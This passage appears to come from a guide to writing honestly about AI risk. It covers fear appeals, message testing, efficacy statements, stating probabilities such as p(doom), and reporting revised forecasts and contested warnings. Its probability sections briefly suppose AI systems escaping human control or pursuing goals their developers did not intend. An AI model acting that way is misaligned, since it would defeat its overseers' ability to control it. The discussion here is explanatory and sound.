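The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people who had already spent several minutes on the survey may have just wanted to finish. When the researchers adjusted for time, some approaches still reduced planting, but others increased it. The fall in policy support among doubters is harder to attribute to tiredness, and it matters to anyone writing about AI for an audience that suspects hype.

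People who make short videos about AI usually see the number of shares first, but this experiment suggests that shares are a poor guide to whether a video has persuaded anyone or led anyone to make an effort. It doesn't show that frightening posts spread further, because participants were deciding whether to share a practical tip about food, not the doom text.

A different text described successful collective action, such as the international effort to restore the ozone layer, and argued that there was still time to make a difference. The text increased support for climate policy among people with modest to high belief in climate change, and strengthened belief even among sceptics. It is a useful model for efficacy statements about problems that no individual can solve.

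### The case against extinction messages

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should mostly stop leading with extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want a public movement strong enough to win regulation. They give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction won't produce such a movement.

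Their first reason, drawn from terror management theory, is that people avoid reminders of death. The theory holds that thoughts of death cause anxiety, which people relieve by clinging to their existing worldview and their self-esteem. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most of the public will dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

Terror management theory has a poor replication record. *Many Labs 4* (2019) repeated one of its classic experiments in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants and could not reproduce the result under any conditions. Julia Haaf and colleagues later reanalysed the data, and most of their analyses gave evidence against the effect, as described in Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*. Treger, Benau and Timko reported further failures in *Not so terrifying after all?* (2023), though they could not rule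 out problems with their methods or with recruiting people online. After Chen, Benjamin and colleagues reviewed more than 800 studies in 2025, Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggested that their work might finally discredit the theory.

One part of the theory has held up. In *Registered Replication Report* (Rife and colleagues, 2025), 22 laboratories with 3,447 participants confirmed that researchers can prompt people to have thoughts related to death. This does not show that such thoughts lead people to reject a message.

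Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the theory on fear appeals. Of their 248 samples, 89 involved messages that mentioned death, and none of the theory's three predictions held. When researchers measured the results on the same day, messages that mentioned death had a smaller average effect (0.16) than those that did not (0.34), but the confidence intervals overlapped slightly and both effects were positive. People have not generally dismissed warnings about AI either. In most of the experiments on extinction messages, average estimates of the danger rose.

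The second reason is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. A quantity that doubles ten times grows 1,024-fold, and most people guess far less. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this makes rapid progress in AI feel unrealistic to the public. The bias is well established, but it can explain why people underestimate the urgency only if AI progress will compound in this way, which is part of what experts dispute. Writers can easily counter the bias by working through the doubling with the reader.

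The third reason is the self-reference effect. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This is the most convincing of the three reasons. It fits The Argument's poll, in which many voters called extinction from AI likely but few put AI among their top issues. It also fits Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that stressing both severity and personal susceptibility worked better on average (d = 0.39) than stressing severity alone (d = 0.23), although the intervals overlap.

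One of the paper's own examples, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, complicates its argument. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the film, which is about nuclear war, as a success in changing public opinion. They explain in a footnote that viewers could relate to it because cities had burned within living memory. That is a reasonable defence of the self-reference argument, but it doesn't support the claim about death, since the film showed death on an enormous scale and people still responded.

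They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. Their conclusion could still be right for another reason. Under Witte's model, a warning of extinction would not move people to act if it gave them nothing useful to do, however they felt about death.

### What the Seismic message test measured

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 MaxDiff questions, with four messages in each. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

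Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so chance probably had little effect on the scores of individual messages. The scores for themes are less reliable because each depends on only three messages, and a different writer might have produced better ones on extinction or worse ones on jobs. In the mental health theme, for example, one message about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, the average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

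The abstract also overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". In the body of the paper, the theme came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The larger problem is that people who choose a message from a list may not act on it. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but they did not observe anyone doing either. Their focus groups gave reason to doubt that the winning theme would lead to action. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

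Research in other fields shows that the gap between attitudes and behaviour can be large. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that the frightening message made no difference. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* found that telling people their carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although large environmental organisations recommend doing so.

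The test therefore shows only that, in October 2025, Americans found these three messages about existential risk less compelling than these messages about jobs and children. That result can help a campaigner choose what to test next, but it doesn't show that extinction messages cannot work. The test also predates the Medicare breach and the public warnings from AI companies' own staff, which may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

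### Informing and mobilising

Trippenbach and colleagues set out to mobilise people, and much of their advice makes sense only for that purpose. Someone informing the public wants readers to understand a risk well enough to make up their own minds. A science journalist has therefore succeeded even if a reader understands the danger from AI and decides that housing matters more, an outcome a campaigner would count as a failure.

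The two purposes call for different subjects. A campaigner may reasonably talk about jobs because voters care about jobs. But a journalist shouldn't withhold a subject just because it fails to mobilise people, so one reporting that a company has lost control of an AI agent can't switch to unemployment because it mobilises more people.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about immediate harms will produce laws that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They concede that it might produce only shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots. An organisation can use this strategy honestly if its claims about jobs and children are accurate and it is open about its wider aims. If it hides those aims, supporters who find out later may feel used.

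Their advice on vivid stories is harder to defend. They acknowledge that a story such as the death of a teenager after conversations with a chatbot can make a harm seem more common than it is, yet they recommend using such stories to raise public concern "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that knows a story will give this false impression and doesn't correct it is sensational, even if every detail is true. Campaigners may choose the most moving subject, but they owe readers the same accuracy as journalists do.

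### Efficacy statements about AI

An efficacy statement should name an action, show that the reader can carry it out and explain what it would achieve. Writers are most tempted to exaggerate the last of these.

| Danger | What a reader can do | A truthful promise | An exaggerated promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scam call in a relative's voice | Hang up and ring the relative on a number you already have | This will usually expose an impostor | You will never fall for a scam again |
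| A child relying on a chatbot | Ask which chatbots the child uses, and what for | You will know more about the risk, though the product will be no safer | One conversation will keep your child safe |
| Loss of control of advanced AI | Write to a representative about a particular proposal | Your view will count for more if many others write too | Your email could save humanity |

The third row is the hardest, because ordinary citizens cannot make an AI system safe and have little influence on the companies that build them. They can, however, influence the law a little. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research crediting nearly 300 American interest groups with at least one policy change since 1945, which shows that organised pressure can work. It doesn't show how often, because a list of successful groups leaves out those that failed. They also cite evidence that officials and institutions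 mostly decide the outcome when the public pays little attention to an issue, which gives citizens some reason to speak up before a decision.

A single, specific request is probably better than a general call to stay alert. In the experiments that Tannenbaum and colleagues reviewed, fear appeals worked better when they recommended one-time actions rather than repeated ones. One-time actions are also easier to describe honestly.

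When readers can do nothing useful about a danger, a journalist should still report it, and can say who is able to act, what they are doing and what they have failed to do. Inventing a task to make readers feel better would falsely reassure them.

The following message is invented, but campaigns often write in this style:

> Big Tech is building a machine that will outthink us all, and it has no idea how to control it. If it succeeds, your children will not live to grow up. Wake up before it's too late.

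It treats a disputed outcome as certain and implies a date that nobody knows. "Wake up" sounds like advice, but there is no way to follow it. Suppose that a parliament is about to vote on a bill requiring safety tests for advanced AI. The campaign could write this instead:

> **Emailing your MP about the AI testing bill**
>
> AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most kinds of work. Hundreds of scientists and other public figures, including the heads of three leading AI companies, have called for the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority. Experts disagree about how large that risk is. In March, Parliament will vote on a bill that would require independent safety tests before companies release their most powerful systems. Tests can miss problems, so the bill would not remove the danger, but it could keep some unsafe systems from reaching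 the public. If you support the bill, you can email your MP before the vote, which takes about ten minutes and requires no expertise. One email is unlikely to decide the vote, but MPs are more likely to notice a subject when many constituents write about it.

The new version is still alarming because it mentions extinction. The mention of ten minutes and the reassurance about expertise address self-efficacy, while the sentences on what the bill and the email could achieve address response efficacy. Both of those sentences include a limit, so the campaign may lose a few emails but avoids promising too much. Fewer people may also share the new version than shared the original.

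A newspaper could keep the first two paragraphs, but it would need a different headline, such as "MPs to vote on safety tests for advanced AI". Instead of the request, it would print the main arguments for and against the bill, the date of the vote and where to read the text. Readers would then have what they need to act, including those who want to write to their MP to oppose the bill.

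## Stating probabilities, forecasts and gaps in knowledge

In the rewritten message about the testing bill, the campaign told readers only that experts disagree about how large the risk of extinction is. Some readers would want a number, and experts have given many. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun believes it is effectively zero. Readers can't learn much from either figure unless they know exactly what it is the probability of.

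### What a probability has to specify

A writer who gives a probability about AI should specify the event, the period, the conditions, whose estimate it is and what it is based on. People often state their p(doom) without any of these. The researcher in this table is invented.

| Element | What "her p(doom) is 20%" leaves open | A complete statement |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Whether humanity dies out or only loses control of its future | Human extinction caused by AI |
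| Period | This decade, this century or ever | Before 2100 |
| Conditions | Whether governments and companies change course | If no government restricts AI development |
| Whose estimate | Whether her colleagues agree | One safety researcher at a university |
| Basis | Whether she has data or a model | Her own judgement of the published arguments |

The way an event is defined can greatly change the forecast. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The two events sound almost identical, but the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. A journalist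 who reported only one of these dates would badly mislead readers about what the researchers expected.

Conditions are easy to leave out in conversation. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is 60% if governments don't intervene and 5% if they do, and that there is an 80% chance they will. The person's overall estimate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%. They could truthfully say 60% in one interview and 16% in the next, and a reporter might conclude that they had changed their mind.

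Kestin and Soares took their Harvard question from the researcher survey but added the condition that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer before the talk was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The added condition may have raised the answers, so "Harvard audience ten times as worried as AI experts" would be a poor headline. As Kestin and Soares point out, the audience also chose from ranges while the researchers typed a number, and the two surveys were more than two years apart.

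How much readers can rely on an estimate depends partly on the evidence behind it. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain can draw on thousands of similar days, but nobody has a comparable record of what happens when a civilisation builds advanced AI. A p(doom) therefore mostly expresses epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough. A single research result could reasonably change someone's p(doom) a great deal, unlike the chance of rolling a six with a fair die, which stays at one in six however much anyone studies dice. Forecasters can test their calibration on questions that get answered every month, but a good record on those questions is only indirect evidence that their estimates of extinction risk are reliable.

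### Words and numbers

Writers who dislike numbers often use "likely" or "unlikely" instead. People differ considerably in how they interpret such words, according to research cited in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). Even among researchers, "unlikely" meant 10–40% to Grace and colleagues but 5–20% to Kestin and Soares. A reader who sees only the word might therefore think of anything from 5% to 40%.

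The scale Kestin and Soares gave their audience is reasonable to adopt because it covers every probability and uses ordinary language. The last column converts the percentages into chances.

| Words | Probability | As a chance |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely or impossible | Under 5% | Less than 1 in 20 |
| Unlikely | 5–20% | 1 in 20 to 1 in 5 |
| Possible but unlikely | 20–40% | 1 in 5 to 2 in 5 |
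| Roughly a coin flip | 40–60% | 2 in 5 to 3 in 5 |
| More likely than not | 60–80% | 3 in 5 to 4 in 5 |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 4 in 5 to 19 in 20 |
| Near certain | Above 95% | More than 19 in 20 |

The scale's main weakness is its lowest step, which groups a 4% chance with something impossible. A 4% chance of extinction would be an emergency, so the writer should give the number for anything below 5%. Printing the figures beside the word every time, as in "unlikely (5–20%)", is also better than explaining the scale once and expecting readers to remember it. "Could" and "may" do not belong on the scale because they apply to almost anything.

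The *International AI Safety Report 2026* forecasts AI capabilities mostly in words. It describes four scenarios for 2030, from a halt in progress to a dramatic acceleration, and calls them all plausible without assigning probabilities. This doesn't mean that each has a 25% chance. Elsewhere the report notes that experts disagree, and it ends its discussion of future capabilities with a list of gaps in the evidence.

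When the report does give probabilities, it says who made them. In a pilot study, researchers asked how likely AI was to progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18% when they assumed that AI systems would outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These forecasters must be the superforecasters, since the specialists were already at 20%, but the report should have said so.

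This approach avoids inventing precise figures where there is little evidence, but a minister reading the word "plausible" can't tell whether to plan for a 5% chance or a 50% one.

### What stating uncertainty does to trust

Many scientists and journalists worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531. In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third saw the figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

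Combining the four online experiments gave the following effect sizes (d), compared with a figure on its own.

| What readers saw | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure with a range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A figure with a verbal statement | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range made people notice the uncertainty, but it reduced their trust in the number only slightly and barely affected their trust in its source. The verbal statement reduced trust more. This doesn't prove that numbers are better than words in general, because the two versions contained different information. Someone who reads "somewhat higher or lower" can't tell whether the error might be a thousand people or a million.

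People who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" did not see the number as any more uncertain than people who read it without the words "an estimated" did. Putting those words before a p(doom) therefore probably won't make readers see it as more uncertain.

In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, which also made no clear difference to how uncertain the figure seemed to readers. They suspect that readers could not judge whether the range was wide or narrow without more context. A writer can provide that context by explaining what the range means for the conclusion. For example, the range for the fall in unemployment was 17,000 to 215,000, so unemployment might have barely fallen, or fallen by nearly twice the headline figure.

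The results held in an experiment on migration statistics, a divisive subject. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less than others did, but stating the uncertainty affected both groups in the same way. On the BBC site, some readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% and others saw an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Readers who saw the range thought the figure less certain, but trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist about as much as the others did.

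All these experiments were about measurements of the past or present. People may respond differently to forecasts, and much of what they want to know about AI is a forecast. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people read a prediction of future COVID-19 deaths. Those who saw a range had less trust in scientists in general afterwards than those who saw a single number.

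Readers also differ in how they interpret uncertainty. Across several older studies of environmental risk described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took it as a sign of the opposite. In a small set of focus groups on breast cancer screening, a graph with a confidence interval confused women in the less-educated groups and lowered their trust in the information. A think-aloud test before publication would reveal this kind of confusion.

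A small loss of trust is not necessarily a failure because, as van der Bles and colleagues point out, people who had assumed a number was exact can reasonably trust it less after learning that it isn't. Hiding the uncertainty to keep their trust would be a form of sensational framing, because it would present a weak finding as settled.

### The survey of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues used three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and randomly assigned each researcher to one.

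| What might cause the catastrophe | Answers in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans' inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the total of the answers divided by their number. A few high answers can pull the mean far above the median. If five people answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.2%, as in the first row. Neither figure is "the" probability, and printing both shows readers that opinions were lopsided.

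The second row shows a higher probability for a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI than for one caused by AI advances in general, which is inconsistent because the second category includes the first. The 2022 survey produced the same pattern, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) suggested that this might be because different people had answered each question and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People tend to give round answers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. But in 2023 the means also differed by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance. Perhaps naming a specific route to disaster made it easier to imagine.

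Journalists have made several mistakes with these figures. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presents the median answer as a consensus. The article's first sentence is about AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, but the question about control had a median of 10%. Both the headline and that sentence omit disempowerment. TIME was more careful, reporting that a majority saw at least a 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes". AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against another misreading, that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe.

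An honest sentence based on the first row would be:

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will one day cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5%, and the mean was 16% because some researchers gave much higher figures.

If there is room for another sentence, it should explain that the researchers' estimates are educated guesses. The researchers are experts in AI, not forecasting, and Grace and colleagues warn that these predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. In a related study, giving college graduates examples of rare events lowered their estimates of existential risk from AI almost a millionfold. AI Impacts doubts in its *FAQ* that this undermines the researchers' answers, because someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% would be more likely to type 0% or 1% than 5%.

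Critics have also questioned who took part. About 15% of the people invited responded, and those who already worried about AI might have been keener to do so. AI Impacts reports that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median was also 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. That is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't address the concern raised by Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her own invitation. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she speculated that busy senior people were less likely to reply than junior ones, which might affect how much wisdom went into the answers.

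Nobody knows how many respondents were thinking of literal extinction. AI Impacts concedes that the share may be low, since some wrote about other disasters when given the chance. Shortening "extinction or disempowerment" to "extinction", even for a headline, therefore exaggerates the result. The survey is also three years old, so a writer should give its date.

A 2023 essay in the New York Times opened with the earlier survey, from 2022. The essayists wrote that over 700 top academics and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies" had been asked about future risk, and that "half of those surveyed" gave a 10% or greater chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from future AI systems.

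The survey had 738 participants, but each question went to only some of them. The essayists' claim matches the question about failing to control AI, which had a median of 10% and 162 answers. Half of 162 is 81 people, whereas half of 738 would be 369. The broader question, about AI advances in general, had a median of 5% and 149 answers. The participants had published at either of two large machine-learning conferences, and the organisers did not select them for working at leading companies.

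The small number is less damaging than it looks. The organisers chose at random who would see each question, so the 162 were a fair sample of the participants, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The more serious faults are that the essayists chose the question with the higher median and left out that it was about losing control. They also compared AI to a passenger plane. Engineers can base the risk of a crash on tests and millions of past flights, so the comparison makes the researchers' guesses seem much better founded than they were. The essayists could have written:

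In a 2022 survey, half of the 162 AI researchers who answered one question saw at least a 10% chance that humans will fail to control advanced AI, with consequences as bad as extinction. On a broader question about the dangers of AI, the median answer was 5%.

### Reporting a forecast that has changed

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecast timelines. The group is known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed month-by-month scenario of rapid progress. Its latest forecast concerns the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather depend entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

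Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That range runs from "possible but unlikely" to "more likely than not" on the scale above, so a reporter should print the numbers.

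The main reason for the change was a report on Anthropic by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's internal models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the forecasters' figure of a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI.

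METR's estimate has three ranges around it. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but METR's estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty the statistical method accounts for, so a writer who prints it alone may make the estimate look firmer than METR believes it is. The 80% figure has no such interval, and readers should know that METR called it a guess.

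Presenting the new forecast as a fact misrepresents it. The forecasters themselves came close to doing so in the subtitle of their post, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement. The subtitle omits the "likely" and the condition about a slowdown that appear in the text. The condition matters because Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model only 20 days later. A six-week delay at one company may not count as substantial, but readers can't judge that if they don't know about the condition.

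A large change in a forecast can be the correct response to surprising evidence, so it doesn't prove that the forecasters never knew what they were doing. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance, or odds of one to three, and then sees evidence that is six times as likely if the event is coming as it is otherwise. The odds become six to three, so the probability rises to 67%, even though there was nothing wrong with the original forecast.

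In this case, something was probably wrong with the group's model, since even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better methods and evidence made them feel "somewhat more confident". Lifland and colleagues now say that the model was wrong and that they could not reach strong conclusions about why. They also warn that they published quickly and may have made errors. Their methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

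The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions, which is a point in its favour, because forecasters who can tell that they will keep shortening their forecasts should shorten them now. By the time *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for a less demanding milestone, the automation of software engineering, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Because the milestones differ, these dates should not be plotted on one graph without an explanation.

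The title *AI 2027* has added to the confusion. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster might give an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with 45% left for later or never. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. A reporter who hears "I expect it in 2027" should therefore ask whether the forecaster means the most likely year or the median.

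A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), shows how easily reporting can muddle a revised forecast. Its headline means roughly "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune: super AI researcher may arrive next year". "Changes his tune" suggests a retraction, but Kokotajlo had updated a forecast. The summary line wrongly has the forecast date for the superhuman researcher moving forward by five months. Five months was the gap between the speed-up METR had estimated and the one in the *AI 2027* scenario, and Kokotajlo's own forecast had moved by about a year or more. The body of the article is much better, because its writer gives METR's confidence interval, explains that the 80% is a guess and notes that METR had removed some of its supporting evidence from the public version.

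A short news item could read:

> **Forecasters now expect AI to be able to replace top AI researchers in 2027**
>
> The AI Futures Project thinks AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial, deliberate slowdown. In August, the member of the group who expected this soonest gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The main reason for the change is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because METR withheld some of the evidence. The forecasters say that their earlier model did not predict the speed-up and that they do not yet know why.

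The old and new forecasts refer to the same milestone, and the reason for the change follows immediately. The last sentence acknowledges the error without mocking it. "Expect" in the headline is a little strong for "probably", but the first sentence corrects it.

### When no number is defensible

For some questions, any single number would mislead. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the probability of losing control of AI "particularly contested" and described the competing views rather than averaging them. In a passage that *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes, it said that some experts considered loss of control within the next several years implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because it would be so severe.

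That is a good model because it tells readers more than "nobody knows". People can take "nobody knows" to mean that the risk is negligible or about 50%, but neither follows. Experiments by van der Bles and colleagues also suggest that vague admissions of uncertainty reduce trust more than specific ones do, though the experiments did not test statements without a number.

It helps to say which evidence is missing. For loss of control, the 2025 report listed studies of the abilities an AI system would need, observations of systems pursuing goals their developers had not intended, and more realistic mathematical models. It added that evidence from independent evaluators would be especially valuable because companies have a financial interest in what they find about their own products.

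Writers can sometimes give a defensible number for part of the question. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends trying to measure how often each of the most promising methods of controlling AI would succeed. A writer could report such a result as long as readers understand that it is the success rate of one safeguard under test, not the chance that humanity keeps control.

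Readers may still have to decide something. As AI Impacts argues, a government that hurries a technology along or regulates it is already betting on a guess about the future, whether or not anyone has written the guess down. The *International AI Safety Report* makes a similar point about time: if the risk turns out to be substantial, people who waited for it to become clear may have too little time left to prepare. A writer can explain this without inventing a probability:

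Some experts think people are likely to lose control of advanced AI in the next several years, while others think this is implausible. There are no past cases from which to estimate the probability, and researchers do not yet know exactly which abilities an AI system would need to escape human control. Better safeguards could take years to develop, so governments must decide how much to prepare before anyone can say how large the risk is.

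## Reporting grave warnings when experts disagree and speakers have interests

Nobody can yet measure the risk of losing control of AI, so the public relies heavily on expert opinion. Some experts say AI will probably kill everyone. Others dismiss such talk as speculation that helps AI companies raise money. People on both sides may have salaries, reputations or causes at stake. A reporter can't settle the dispute, but can state each position fairly and tell readers what each speaker's claim is based on.

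### Whether to soften an extreme view

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard book talk, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). "It" is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Lawfare quotes their warning that if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

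Some people who fear that AI could cause extinction prefer to talk to officials about job losses or terrorists using chatbots. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares objects that this is dishonest. He says listeners notice, because people argue badly for concerns they privately consider secondary. He also thinks it is unnecessary, since officials have often responded well to frank conversation. He adds that laws against deepfakes would not stop a company from building superintelligence, and that there may be no time to introduce the public to the subject gradually.

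The point about honesty is the hardest to answer. An expert who has other worries but talks only about terrorists will give listeners a false idea of what the expert believes, even if everything the expert says about terrorists is true.

But a sincere statement can still go beyond the evidence. Yudkowsky told Semafor that people have long been reluctant to sound alarmist, and that somebody eventually has to say what is happening. His interviewer replied that the book's argument can't be disproved, and judged extinction possible but probably very unlikely (Albergotti, 2025, *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the same complaint in the title of their critique, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

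That complaint is only partly fair. Nobody can test in advance either a prediction of human extinction or a prediction that superintelligence will be harmless. But researchers can test some of the steps in the argument, such as whether AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. A reporter could ask people on both sides which result would change their minds.

There is little evidence on whether blunt warnings persuade people better than cautious ones. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares reports that he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares admits that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general, who doubted that AI was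 leading towards human extinction but still wanted precautions.

Soares also describes an argument with a friend who helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. After the bill failed, the friend thought a slightly milder version might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary industrial regulation because its supporters had not said plainly that they feared extinction. He concedes that the events fitted both views. Astral Codex Ten notes that both camps are sincere and that each "coincidentally" thinks its own message is better public relations.

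Soares is criticising what his colleagues leave out, not their tone, and he accepts that apparent arrogance can provoke a backlash. A speaker can state an extreme view calmly and admit that it is unusual:

> I think AI will probably kill everyone if companies build superintelligence soon. Most AI researchers think the chance is much lower. I'd like to explain why I disagree.

A reporter should quote a grave warning at full strength, because softening it would misreport what the speaker thinks. But the reporter's own sentences have to match the evidence. "Soares expects superintelligence to kill everyone" is accurate, while "Superintelligence will kill everyone" presents his forecast as a fact.

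### The case against doomsday talk

In June 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. They argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating technology companies. They also thought this image let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The editors still gave a warning of catastrophe themselves, about an arms race in military AI.

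In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), Ball complains that journalists accept the AI industry's idea of who counts as an expert. He describes a September interview on the BBC's *Newsnight* in which Geoffrey Hinton said it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. The presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god."

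Ball is right that this was a missed opportunity. She could have asked how anyone arrives at such a figure, or why other computer scientists reject it. But the summary above his essay describes the extinction story as "imposed by the AI industry itself", and the essay contains evidence against that. The industry may have amplified the story but did not invent it. Ball traces the warnings back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company, and notes that Hinton left Google to speak more freely.

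Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whatever executives believe or intend, talk of extinction gives them a convenient way to avoid discussing known harms. She finds the timing suspicious because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

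She could be right about politicians, whom Hoes and Gilardi did not test in their experiments on distraction. The timing of a warning is weaker evidence, because critics have objected to AI for years and a warning in almost any month would have coincided with some of their objections.

### Why a small chance can matter

Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that extinction from AI could deserve serious attention even if critics are right that it is speculative and unlikely. Price reasons that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors already apply this principle when they examine many patients whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

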